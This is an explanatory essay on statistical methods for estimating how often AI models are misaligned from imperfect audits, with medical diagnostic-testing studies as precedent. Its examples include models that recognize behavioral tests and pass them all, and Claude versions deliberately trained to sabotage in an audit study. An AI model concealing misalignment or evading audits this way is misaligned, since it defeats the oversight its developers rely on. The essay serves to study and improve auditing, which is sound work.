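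A second simulation used 500 answers, 50 of them chosen at random and labeled. With a J of 0.75, the typical error in estimated prevalence was 0.083 from the judge's ratings alone, 0.068 from the labels alone and 0.037 from both together. With a J of 0.20, the errors were 0.318, 0.065 and 0.064, so the judge's 5,000 ratings added almost nothing to the 50 labels.

Labels can be more useful when an analyst has many different judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used labels for half the items in four benchmarks to adjust the probabilities from panels of 38 to 174 judges. The adjusted probabilities were usually better with the whole panel than with only the most accurate judges. Even a judge that is worse than chance can help, because the labels show that its votes should count in reverse.

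### Scores on a scale

An auditor needs more data to use severity grades than to use only "flagged" and "cleared". *AGORA* examines how many items an analyst needs to use such grades well. It compares Dawid and Skene's method with its own, also called AGORA, which treats quality as a continuous scale and estimates how closely each judge's ratings follow it.

Dawid and Skene's method ignores the order of the grades. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge, whereas AGORA estimates five values. Even if quality comes in three to ten discrete steps and both methods describe it correctly, Dawid and Skene's method almost always needs more items than AGORA to reach the same accuracy. With only two categories, both methods need the same number of items, so AGORA has no advantage for an auditor who has only yes-or-no results.

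The paper tests both methods on ratings of news summaries, chatbot replies and translations, using 100 randomly chosen panels of five AI judges. The figures are correlations with human ratings, where one would be perfect agreement in ranking:

| Benchmark | Items | Simple average | Dawid and Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
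| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a simple average on all three benchmarks with 50 items, but better with all the items. An auditor with 56 AI models and a five-point severity scale would be in much the same position as an analyst with 50 items. AGORA would probably rank the audited models better, but it gives a position on a scale rather than a sensitivity or specificity, and it also assumes that the judges err independently.

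Small samples may also make the probabilities for individual cases less informative. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, uncertainty estimates from Dawid and Skene's method predicted which majority votes were wrong with an AUROC of 0.73 on a benchmark with 28,084 items and 17 judges. On a benchmark with 200 items and five judges, the AUROC was 0.55, hardly better than chance. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so size may not fully explain the gap.

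### From judging answers to auditing models

The mathematics of repeated ratings also applies to repeated tests, with audited models in place of answers and runs of the same test in place of ratings. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits with each tool. If runs on the same model had a correlation of 0.7, close to the median that Zhang and Martinez found, 16 runs on each of 56 independent models would provide about as much information as single runs on 78. For a known group of 11 misaligned models, doing 16 runs on each instead of one would reduce the margin of error for a sensitivity of 0.70 from 27 percentage points to 23.

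The size of the correlation may differ for other tests. Zhang and Martinez studied one kind of task with one sampling setting, and do not claim that their figures apply elsewhere. A red-teaming exercise starts a new conversation each time, so its results could vary more than a judge's verdicts on a fixed text. In one AuditBench model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles. Rerunning a linear probe on the same text adds no information, because it gives the same score every time.

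An auditor can still use reruns to make a test more stable. For example, a rule could flag an audited model if at least half of ten red-teaming runs find serious misbehavior. The latent class model then counts the ten runs as one result, which avoids treating repeated mistakes as independent evidence.

Zhang and Martinez also had two advantages that an auditor lacks. They could draw hundreds of separate answers from a benchmark, and people could label those answers by comparing them with a reference. They sensibly advise estimating J from a small labeled sample before trusting an unlabeled analysis, but an auditor has no comparable sample of naturally misaligned models.

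Concealment by a model is also harder to deal with than a judge's repeated errors. A judge may misread one answer and read the next correctly, so a varied set of answers reveals both its good and bad judgments. But a misaligned model that recognizes every run of a behavioral test can pass them all, so a hundred passes may provide little more evidence about its alignment than one.

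## Adding known cases and prior knowledge

Rerunning a test adds little if a misaligned AI model can pass it every time. An auditor may learn more from information outside the test results, such as a plausible range for a probe's false positive rate or a set of models known to be aligned or misaligned. Such information can settle questions that the counts of each combination of test results cannot, but any error in it carries over into the estimates.

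### Prior distributions

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible the analyst considers each value of an unknown quantity before seeing the results. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, applied this to two tests in a single group, which leaves five unknowns and only three free proportions. Earlier researchers had closed the gap by treating some of the error rates as exactly known. Joseph and colleagues used ranges instead.

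Their data came from 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Stool examinations found the intestinal worm *Strongyloides* in 40 of them, while a blood test for antibodies was positive in 125. The apparent prevalence was therefore 25% by stool examination and 77% by blood test. Stool examinations miss many infections, and the blood test can react to other parasites or to an infection that has been cured.

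Experts in tropical disease supplied a 95% range for each error rate, and the researchers turned each range into a beta distribution. A beta distribution with parameters a and b carries about as much information as earlier results from a + b people. For the specificity of the stool examination, a was 71.25 and b was 3.75, equivalent to testing 75 uninfected people and getting about 71 negative results. The researchers treated every prevalence from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

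| Quantity | Prior range | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0–100% | 76% | 52–91% |
| Stool examination's sensitivity | 5–45% | 31% | 22–44% |
| Stool examination's specificity | 90–100% | 96% | 91–99% |
| Blood test's sensitivity | 65–95% | 89% | 80–95% |
| Blood test's specificity | 35–100% | 67% | 36–95% |

They calculated these results with a Gibbs sampler, which resembles Dawid and Skene's algorithm but draws random values instead of computing averages. It draws a plausible number of infected people for each pattern of test results, uses those numbers to draw a new prevalence and new error rates, and repeats. After 20,500 rounds, the spread of the draws shows which values are compatible with both the data and the priors.

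The estimate of the blood test's specificity stayed close to its prior, partly because the data included only about 39 uninfected people. The prevalence estimate also depended on the priors. Widening the prior range for every error rate by 10 percentage points gave a prevalence interval of 41% to 91%, and narrowing the ranges by 10 points gave 58% to 94%. Even so, ranges represented the uncertainty better than exact values would have. Using the blood test alone, Joseph and colleagues obtained an interval of 23% to 99%. Fixing the test's sensitivity at exactly 80% and its specificity at exactly 70% would have narrowed the interval to 78% to 99% without any new evidence.

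### Why more data does not remove the prior

A prior usually matters less as data accumulate, because the likelihood increasingly favors values close to the truth. But if two sets of values, θ₁ and θ₂, predict the same results, their likelihoods are equal and cancel:

posterior(θ₁) ÷ posterior(θ₂) = prior(θ₁) ÷ prior(θ₂)

This happens in the running example if the auditor has only the interpretability tool and the behavioral test, because prevalences of 10%, 20% and 30% then fit the results equally well. An auditor who initially thought the 20% explanation twice as plausible as the 10% one would still think so after auditing a million models.

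An auditor could get a single answer by using a prior that fixes one of the unknowns. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) notes that this can be unsuitable for analysts who want robust conclusions. A prior that treats all values as equally plausible still affects the answer. It gives a false positive rate of 90% the same weight as one of 5%, and few auditors believe the two are equally likely.

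Comparing the prior with the posterior shows roughly how much the data contributed. *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* (Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 25 Bayesian latent class studies. Where researchers had used informative priors, the prior and posterior overlapped by a median of 61% for sensitivity and 30% for specificity, so the data had changed the specificity estimates more. A large overlap can also mean that the prior was right. Seven of the 25 studies did not check how much their results depended on the priors.

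### Combining priors with linked errors

Priors can also help when an analyst has enough tests but few cases. Hemati, Meletis and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, studied a chronic intestinal infection in 73 sheep and 54 goats from Iranian flocks. They used two blood tests for antibodies and two tests for the bacterium in feces, PCR and culture. Because the tests in each pair could easily err together, they added one covariance per pair for infected animals and another for uninfected animals. The model then had 13 unknowns for each species and 15 free proportions from which to estimate them.

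Although the data should have been enough by that count, many of the 16 patterns never occurred, and the results were unstable when the researchers treated all values as equally plausible. They therefore used priors for the four specificities, centered on 95% for the blood tests and 98% for the fecal tests.

In sheep, the estimated sensitivity was 68% for the new antibody test (interval 43% to 95%) and 29% for culture (15% to 51%). The estimated specificity of PCR was 98%, the same as the center of its prior. An auditor with about 70 AI models should expect intervals at least as wide, and might also get a specificity estimate close to the value assumed.

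The covariances need similar caution. Hemati and colleagues did not allow them to be negative, so a positive estimate was not evidence of a link. Without that restriction, the interval for the covariance between the two antibody tests among infected animals extended below zero, although the estimated sensitivities and specificities changed little.

### How known cases enter the likelihood

Suppose the auditor also tests some AI models whose status is known. For pattern 101, where the interpretability tool and red-teaming flag an audited model and the behavioral test clears it, the likelihood contains one of these terms:

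| Status | Term |
|---|---|
| Unknown | p × Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) × Se₃ + (1 − p) × FP₁ × (1 − FP₂) × FP₃ |
| Known to be misaligned | Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) × Se₃ |
| Known to be aligned | FP₁ × (1 − FP₂) × FP₃ |

The prevalence p does not appear in the last two terms because the auditor chose how many known cases to include, so their number is not evidence of how common misalignment is. If the auditor had drawn AI models at random and then established their status, the terms would be multiplied by p and 1 − p. In Dawid and Skene's algorithm, the auditor fixes each known case's probability of misalignment at one or zero.

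Very few known cases are enough to tell which class is the misaligned one. With the true values from the running example, all three tests flag a misaligned AI model with probability 0.336. Under the mirror-image solution, that probability is 0.00075, so a single model that is known to be misaligned and is flagged by all three tests favors the correct solution by 448 to 1.

Estimating the error rates takes more known cases, but these can also reveal errors the tests share, which three tests on unlabeled models cannot. With 100 known cases representative of the misaligned models in the partial-concealment example, the auditor could estimate the covariance of the behavioral test and red-teaming with a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. If the auditor used the known cases only to estimate this covariance, the resulting range for the prevalence would be about 18% to 24%.

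Medical evidence favors this approach when a condition is rare. *Latent Class Analysis* considers a proposal by Albert and Dodd to establish the true status of some people and analyze them together with everyone else. It concludes from simulations of schistosomiasis tests that this information is needed when prevalence is low to reduce bias in the estimated sensitivities and specificities. Zhang and Martinez likewise found that a few labels greatly improved estimates of prevalence from AI judgments.

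All of this requires known and unknown cases to respond to the tests in the same way. The EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with the target condition*, guidance for medical studies, explains why they may not. Sensitivity is often higher when more patients have advanced disease, and false positives are typically rarer when the people without the disease are healthier. Similarly, AI models of known status can differ from others in how severely the misaligned ones are misaligned and in how free of problems the aligned ones are.

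### Planted flaws

Models with planted misalignment are the easiest known positives to obtain, but the two-group example showed that they can badly mislead if natural misalignment is harder to detect. Matching the strength of the behavior does not solve this. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same submarine quirk at the same strength using different training data, and it was consistently harder for their tools to detect when the data were synthetic. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the most detectable quirks. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation probably wasn't just chance.

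They recommend testing each tool on AI models made in many different ways, and not treating the result from any single one as meaningful. An auditor could also give each training method its own sensitivity in the latent class model. Activation oracles succeeded 29% of the time on models that imitated a model trained on example conversations and 22% on those that imitated a model trained on documents, compared with the 6% for preference training and 41% for direct training mentioned earlier. The range from 6% to 41% reflects the uncertainty about natural misalignment better than a narrow interval from one method would, although the natural rate could fall outside it.

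The auditor can also give planted cases less weight. Suppose an interpretability tool flags 40 of 50 planted models. Used at full weight as a prior, these results put the tool's sensitivity between about 0.68 and 0.90. If each planted model counts as only a tenth of a case, the range is 0.40 to 0.99, and the ordinary models have more influence on the estimate. This only widens the range, and there is also reason to center the prior lower. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from three interpretability tools on natural behaviors, even after an AI model had spent a night improving the prompts and settings.

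Planting a behavior damages some models too much for them to be useful. Wang and colleagues propose checking that each model shows the planted behavior, keeps its general abilities, and produces natural-looking answers and activations. They also suggest averaging the planted model's weights with the original's to undo some of the damage. One published set of planted models kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality, but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Retraining with a different method improved both scores.

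These checks do not ensure that a planted flaw is as hard to detect as a natural one. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Testing the logit lens on models that have lost such knowledge could therefore make its sensitivity look too low.

### Clean baselines

Unmodified AI models can serve as known negatives, but some of them may already be misaligned. This would inflate the estimated false positive rate, as a composite reference standard does when it misses cases. If 5% of these models were misaligned, the interpretability tool's false positive rate in the running example would appear to be 13% instead of 10%. If the auditor used that rate with the tool's correct sensitivity of 0.70, the tool's 2,200 flags would imply a prevalence of 16% instead of 20%. Screening the unmodified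 models with behavioral tests would not remove those that conceal their misalignment.

Baselines can also be too simple, lacking harmless peculiarities that ordinary models may have and that set off an interpretability tool. If the tool flagged only 5% of the baselines, the same calculation would give a prevalence of 26%. The auditor could reduce this problem by including negatives with harmless planted quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. If the tool flags these models, it is detecting unusual training rather than misalignment.

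### Misbehavior confirmed after deployment

Natural misalignment discovered after release avoids the problems of planting. If an investigation rules out innocent explanations, the auditor could rerun the original tests on the version that misbehaved and count it as a known positive. *Estimating the Accuracy of Anal Cytology* similarly treats patients as certain cases if a biopsy found precancerous changes, but leaves the status of all other patients unknown. An auditor should also treat AI models without a confirmed incident as unknown rather than aligned.

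Cases are not confirmed at random, which causes an error that medical researchers call verification bias. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, found 48 methods for correcting it and grouped them partly by whether they assume that verification is random given the recorded information. That assumption would be doubtful here, because open misbehavior is more likely to be noticed than concealed misbehavior.

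If all confirmed cases in the partial-concealment example come from the openly misaligned half, the behavioral test flags 95% of them, although its sensitivity for all misaligned models is 60%. The confirmed cases also show no covariance between the behavioral test and red-teaming, because the two tests' errors are independent within that half. The known cases would therefore seem to support the assumption that makes the estimates wrong, namely that the tests' errors are independent across all misaligned models.

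The auditor could still notice that, with the sensitivities from the confirmed cases, the tests imply different prevalences: 12% based on the behavioral test's flags, 16% based on red-teaming's and 20% based on the interpretability tool's. These estimates should match because all three tests examined the same AI models. If the false positive rates are correct, the confirmed cases cannot be typical of the other misaligned models.

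### A study an auditor could run

1. Define the target condition without mentioning the tests. For example, an AI model could count as misaligned if it pursues goals in ordinary use that its developers did not intend, whether or not it does so under test. The definition should also state how often or how seriously it must do so.

2. Choose tests with unrelated mechanisms. A reasonable set would be a behavioral test, red-teaming with a different judge, and at least two interpretability tools built by separate teams from separate examples. If complete concealment is a concern, the study needs a third independent interpretability tool.

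3. Choose the AI models and simulate the study in advance to see how precise its estimates would be. Most should be ordinary models of unknown status from many families. The known cases should include flaws planted by several methods, harmless quirks and any confirmed misbehavior.

4. Run the tests blind to one another. Each team should receive the models in random order under neutral names, without knowing which have planted flaws, and submit its verdicts before seeing anyone else's. This applies to AI agents too, which should not be able to read file names or notes from the other tests.

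5. Write down the priors and the dependence structure before seeing the results. Okkaoglu and colleagues say that analysts should ideally derive this structure from how the tests work. Here, the auditor would link the behavioral test and red-teaming among misaligned models, and also among aligned models if the same judge scores both. With four tests, even both links leave four free proportions for checking the fit.

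6. Fit the latent class model to the unknown cases alone and then with the known cases added. If the interpretability tool's estimated sensitivity changes greatly, the known cases may not represent the others, or the dependence structure may be wrong.

7. Repeat the analysis under other plausible assumptions. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, for example, compares four algorithms for finding pneumonia cases. It first assumes independent errors, then links the algorithm based on medical codes to two of the others.

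8. Publish the results for every pattern, the analysis plan and the estimates under each set of assumptions, including any that fit poorly.

### Varying the assumed covariance

The partial-concealment example shows why the seventh step matters. Each covariance below, between the behavioral test and red-teaming, fits the eight pattern totals exactly, but the conclusions about individual models differ widely:

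| Assumed covariance among misaligned models | Prevalence | Chance of misalignment if only the interpretability tool flags | Misaligned models among the 5,894 that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 5% | 17 |
| 0.025 | 18.5% | 12% | 43 |
| 0.0525 (true) | 20% | 22% | 80 |
| 0.075 | 21.8% | 34% | 123 |
| 0.100 | 25.2% | 57% | 204 |

These covariances correspond to correlations between zero and 0.42, which is not an extreme range by medical standards. The prevalence changes by less than half across the table, but the chance that a model flagged only by the tool is misaligned rises more than tenfold. An auditor who investigates any model with at least a 10% chance of misalignment would investigate none of these 832 models if they assumed independence, but all of them if they assumed a covariance of 0.025.

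The auditor should also vary the kind of dependence. Varying only the covariance among misaligned models would miss the possibility that the two behavioral methods instead share false alarms on aligned models, as in the earlier example of a judge that misreads harmless answers. If their covariance on aligned models is 0.0225, the same totals give a prevalence of 13.1% and a sensitivity of 0.90 for the interpretability tool.

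### The STARD-BLCM reporting standard

Medical journals widely use a checklist called STARD for studies of diagnostic accuracy, but it was written for studies in which the true disease status is known. *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an adapted version, STARD-BLCM. Researchers who follow it explain what the latent class means biologically, describe the statistical model and its assumptions in detail, and justify the priors in both the main analysis and the sensitivity analysis. Justifying the priors matters most when the data alone cannot determine the answer.

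*Latent class models in diagnostic studies*, a review of 64 earlier studies, found that 28% gave readers no information for checking the assumptions or the fit. This was one reason for the new standard. Hemati and colleagues, who followed the standard, define infection as bacteria persisting long enough to cause a detectable antibody response and sufficient shedding in feces. Readers can therefore tell that their sensitivity estimates may not apply to very early infections.

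Gomez-Buendia and colleagues checked their 25 studies against 28 items from the checklist and judged that the studies met 81% of the requirements. Only three studies explained how they chose their sample size, and about half reported any analysis of how accuracy varied. Auditors would need to report both, since AI models are scarce and a tool's accuracy can depend heavily on how a flaw arose. They should also report details that a medical checklist would not include, such as which AI models share a base model, how each planted flaw was trained in, and which judge scored each test.

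The EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM* page says that reporting guidelines cannot be used to judge whether a study was well designed. In the partial-concealment example, an auditor could meet every reporting requirement, disclose the assumption that errors are independent, and still report a prevalence of 17.4%.

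## What can be concluded without assuming independence

In the partial-concealment example, the same test results fit prevalences from 17.4% to 30%, depending on the covariance the auditor assumes. An auditor who has no good reason to pick one covariance can instead work out which prevalences the results rule out regardless of how the tests' errors are related. Economists call this partial identification. It gives a range of prevalences, and auditing more models does not shrink that range to a single value.

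### Why test results alone are not enough

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer study AI models that label text and whose errors may be linked in any way. They show that without further assumptions, the labels are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%. Let θ be the prevalence and P(u) the observed share of cases with result pattern u. If each pattern is equally common in both classes, then

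θ × P(u) + (1 − θ) × P(u) = P(u)

for every value of θ, which is the whole proof. In the running example, all three tests flag 6.78% of the audited models. If they flag 6.78% of misaligned models and 6.78% of aligned ones, and the other seven patterns are also equally common in both classes, the totals are the same whether 1% or 99% of the models are misaligned. The tests would then agree more often than chance only because they make the same errors.

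Assuming that misaligned models are at least as likely to be flagged as aligned ones does not help, because both could still be equally likely to be flagged. Confidence intervals do not solve the problem either. Suppose a method always gives an interval, and the interval contains the true prevalence at least 95% of the time, however the errors are related. Chen and colleagues prove that such a method must give the full range, 0% to 100%, at least 90% of the time.

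### Bounds from minimum accuracy

The auditor can narrow the range by assuming a minimum accuracy for a test. If the test flags a share w of all cases, its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b, then

(w + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ prevalence ≤ w ÷ a

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off there. The upper bound holds because the test flags at least a share a of the misaligned models, so w can't be less than a times the prevalence. The lower bound comes from assuming as many false alarms as b allows and no missed cases.

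Red-teaming flags 2,800 of the 10,000 audited models in the running example, or 28%. If its sensitivity is at least 0.70 and its specificity is at least 0.80, then between 10% and 40% of the models are misaligned. At 40%, red-teaming would catch 2,800 of the 4,000 misaligned models and raise no false alarms. At 10%, it would catch all 1,000 misaligned models and wrongly flag 1,800 of the 9,000 aligned ones.

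The auditor can do the same for each test. The minimums below are all slightly lower than the true values:

| Test | Flag rate | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 22% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 8–37% |
| Behavioral test | 16% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 7–32% |
| Red-teaming | 28% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 10–40% |

The true prevalence must lie within all three ranges, so it is between 10% and 32%. Using the eight pattern totals as well as the flag rates narrows this slightly, to between 10% and 31%.

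These bounds are much less informative about individual models. Under the same minimums, the share of misaligned models among the 758 that only the interpretability tool flags could be anything from 0% to 81%. The true share is 15%.

If the auditor also knew that red-teaming's sensitivity and specificity were both at most 0.90, its range would narrow from 10–40% to 11–30%. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used limits of this kind early in the COVID-19 pandemic, assuming that tests had a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95 and no false positives. Under those assumptions, if 10% of tests were positive, between 10.5% and 14.3% of the people tested were infected.

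Stoye warns against starting from an assumption about the share of negative results that are correct. An earlier analysis assumed that this share was between 60% and 90%, which implies that at least 10% of the people tested are infected even if every test is negative. Similarly, an auditor who assumes that few of the models that pass are misaligned has already assumed much of the answer.

Repeated runs can narrow the range further. Chen and colleagues simulated five labels per case, with a true prevalence of 65% and minimums of 0.70. The average score alone gave a range of 38% to 81%, while the full distribution of scores gave 48% to 78%. The distribution helps because only a limited number of cases have high scores. If 80% of cases were positive, the positive cases would include so many with low scores that their average score would fall below the minimum.

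### An illustration with toxic text

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on 1,000 responses that experts had checked for toxicity. The experts judged 65% of them toxic. Three AI models labeled the same responses:

| AI model | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1–73.0% |
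| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6–78.9% |

GPT-4's range lies inside the other two, so the weaker models don't narrow it. The researchers set each model's minimum accuracy to its measured accuracy on the same responses, so these bounds had to contain the true prevalence. The example therefore shows how wide the bounds are but doesn't test how reliable they would be in practice. When the researchers used lower confidence limits for the accuracies instead, the combined range widened to 46.8–74.4%.

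The range also widens if researchers record only how many models flagged each response, not which ones. With the measured accuracies, it becomes 34.8–73.1%. For another 28,194 responses, only these counts were available, and the range was 55.4–100%.

Assuming independence would have produced wrong estimates from the published data. Applied to the shares of the eight answer patterns, the three-test formulas, which rely on that assumption, give a prevalence of 51% instead of 65%. They also overestimate sensitivity, giving 0.97 instead of 0.80 for GPT-4 and 0.87 instead of 0.66 for GPT-4 Turbo. Checking the prevalence estimate against the bounds would not have revealed the error, because 51% lies within them.

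### Bounds on a test's own accuracy

In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derives similar bounds on the accuracy of a new test. Computing them requires knowing the reference test's error rates, but not how the two tests' errors are linked.

One application is to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with PCR. Suppose PCR has no false positives but catches only 90% of infections. Of every 1,000 infected people, PCR catches 900, and BinaxNOW misses about 139 of those. If BinaxNOW also misses all 100 that PCR misses, its true false negative rate is 23.9%. The lower bound is 20%, which is still higher than the apparent rate.

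The range is narrow because PCR is assumed to have no false positives. In the running example, red-teaming raises 1,200 false alarms. Even if the auditor knew that red-teaming had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, the interpretability tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. The two tests flag 1,240 of the same models, and the results don't show how many of those are false alarms.

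Obradović also considers the assumption that when the reference is wrong, the new test makes the same error at least half the time. This may be reasonable for two tests that use the same kind of sample. In the running example, it would lower the tool's maximum sensitivity to 42%, below the true value of 70%. A wrong assumption about dependence can therefore exclude the true value even if it only sets a limit on the dependence.

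### Setting the minimums in an alignment audit

An auditor has to estimate a test's minimum sensitivity on AI models known to be misaligned, which in practice are mostly models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and its minimum specificity on models believed to be aligned. For example, red-teaming might have to flag 56 of 70 misaligned models to support a minimum sensitivity of 0.70 with 95% confidence, and clear 170 of 200 aligned models to support a minimum specificity of 0.80 with the same confidence.

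Existing audits are much smaller. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor using an automated auditing agent correctly classified all five, but the agent's own reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Catching all three saboteurs supports a minimum sensitivity of only 0.37, and clearing both benign versions supports a minimum specificity of 0.22. If such an audit flagged 5% of a group of models, up to 14% of the group could be misaligned. The lower bound on the misaligned share would be zero unless the audit flagged more than 78% of the group.

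The detection rate also depends on which planted models are audited. The best tool Sheshadri and colleagues tested uses a second AI model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue. With this tool, their agent found the hidden behavior in 86.6% of audits of the easiest group of models, but only 58.0% of audits overall. The minimum should therefore come from the hardest relevant group rather than from the average across groups.

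Even a cautious minimum for a test's sensitivity can be too high if it is based only on openly misaligned models. In the complete-concealment example, an auditor who set the behavioral test's minimum sensitivity at 0.75 this way would calculate an upper bound on prevalence of 17%, below the true 20%. The lower bound would still be valid, because it depends only on how often the test flags aligned models. But an auditor deciding whether a group of models is safe to release mainly needs the upper bound.

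Chen and colleagues describe another approach that does not need planted models. The auditor could thoroughly investigate a random sample of the 678 models that all three tests flag. If this showed that at least 90% of the 678 were misaligned, the overall prevalence would be at least 0.90 × 6.78%, or 6.1%. The approach requires a way to confirm misalignment, but only for the most suspicious models.

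### What disagreement proves

We can draw some conclusions without knowing anything about the tests' accuracy. When two yes-or-no tests disagree about a case, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of cases on which they disagree. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) used disagreement as a lower bound on the error of machine-learning classifiers in *Co-Validation*. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this kind of reasoning in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* to check judges without knowing the correct answers.

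The interpretability tool and red-teaming disagree on 2,520 of the 10,000 models in the running example. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 25.2%, and they cannot both be more than 87.4% accurate. The true error rates are 14% and 16%, which add up to 30%. The sum is higher than the minimum because both tests are wrong about 240 models, and each of those counts twice. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, gives the exact relationship:

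share of agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the share of cases on which both tests are wrong. The auditor cannot observe e₁₂, and without it disagreement gives only a minimum.

The minimum can be far below the actual error. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) reports that two classifiers trained on the same data disagreed about as often as each one was wrong. The sum of their error rates was therefore about twice the minimum that could be inferred from disagreement alone.

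### Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm

Overall accuracy can also be misleading, since a test that clears every model in the running example is 80% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm therefore requires each judge to exceed a chosen accuracy on every type of case. For every possible mix of correct answers, it checks whether all the judges could meet this requirement given their totals. If they couldn't under any mix, at least one judge must fall short.

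For yes-or-no tests, this is the same as setting a and b to the required accuracy and checking whether the tests' prevalence ranges overlap. They don't overlap when the required accuracy exceeds one minus the difference in flag rates. The behavioral test flags 16% of models and red-teaming flags 28%, so at least one of the two has a sensitivity or specificity of 88% or lower.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) tried this on three AI judges that had marked 281 arithmetic solutions as right or wrong. Each judge was required to be correct on more than half of the right solutions and more than half of the wrong ones. Mistral Large marked 27 solutions as wrong and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234, a difference large enough to trigger the alarm. Both judges did fail the requirement, since Mistral Large caught only 11% of the wrong solutions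 and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 48% of the right ones. Claude Haiku met the requirement, but pairing it with either of the others did not trigger the alarm, even though the other judge was failing.

A later test used 25 comparisons between two chatbot answers, A and B, from the MT-Bench benchmark. The benchmark's creators, voting as a panel, preferred A 5 times, preferred B 10 times and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred A 4 times, preferred B 18 times and called 3 ties. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any required accuracy above 46% would trigger the alarm.

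That figure appears to be wrong. The following results are consistent with both graders' totals:

| Correct verdict | Comparisons | Authors correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Answer B | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In this example, the authors wrongly call a tie six times and GPT-4 wrongly prefers answer B three times. Both graders are correct at least two-thirds of the time on every verdict, so an alarm set to any lower accuracy requirement should not go off. This contradicts the claim in Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that these totals trigger an alarm at 50%. Measured against human experts' verdicts, GPT-4 was reportedly correct on only about 14% of the ties, which a correctly calculated alarm set at 50% would have missed.

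The alarm can also compare verdicts case by case, which can reveal conflicts hidden in the totals. Two judges could give the same number of each verdict but disagree on every case. In the running example, the totals show only that the interpretability tool and red-teaming cannot both be more than 94% accurate on both misaligned and aligned models. Counting the cases where they disagree lowers this limit to 87.4%.

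No version can detect errors that every test shares. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Where the judges also gave the same wrong answer, there was no disagreement to detect. In the complete-concealment example, 248 misaligned models pass all three tests, so they produce no disagreement either.

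### What each level of assumption allows an auditor to say

The next table shows the results of the three approaches for the original running example and the two concealment examples. The true prevalence is 20% in all three examples, and the calibrated bounds use the same minimums as before for the three tests.

| Assumption | Original example | Partial concealment | Complete concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
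| Independent errors | 20% | 17.4% | 10% |
| Minimum accuracies | 10–32% | 10–32% | 8–25% |
| Logic alone | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

If the tests' errors were independent, the auditor could give a single estimate of the prevalence of misalignment and of each test's accuracy, and a probability that each model is misaligned. These estimates are precise enough to guide decisions about individual models, but the first row of the table shows how wrong they can be when the errors are not independent.

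If each test is at least as accurate as its assumed minimum, the auditor could say that between 10% and 32% of the models are misaligned. Someone who doubts a minimum can replace it and recalculate the range. Under complete concealment, the range contains the true prevalence only by chance, because the behavioral test and red-teaming both fall below their assumed minimum sensitivities.

The auditor could conclude from logic alone that the interpretability tool and red-teaming cannot both be more than 87.4% accurate. This is certain if each model is either misaligned or aligned. It would justify re-examining tests that a developer had described as 95% accurate, but it would not show which test was at fault or whether any of the models were misaligned.
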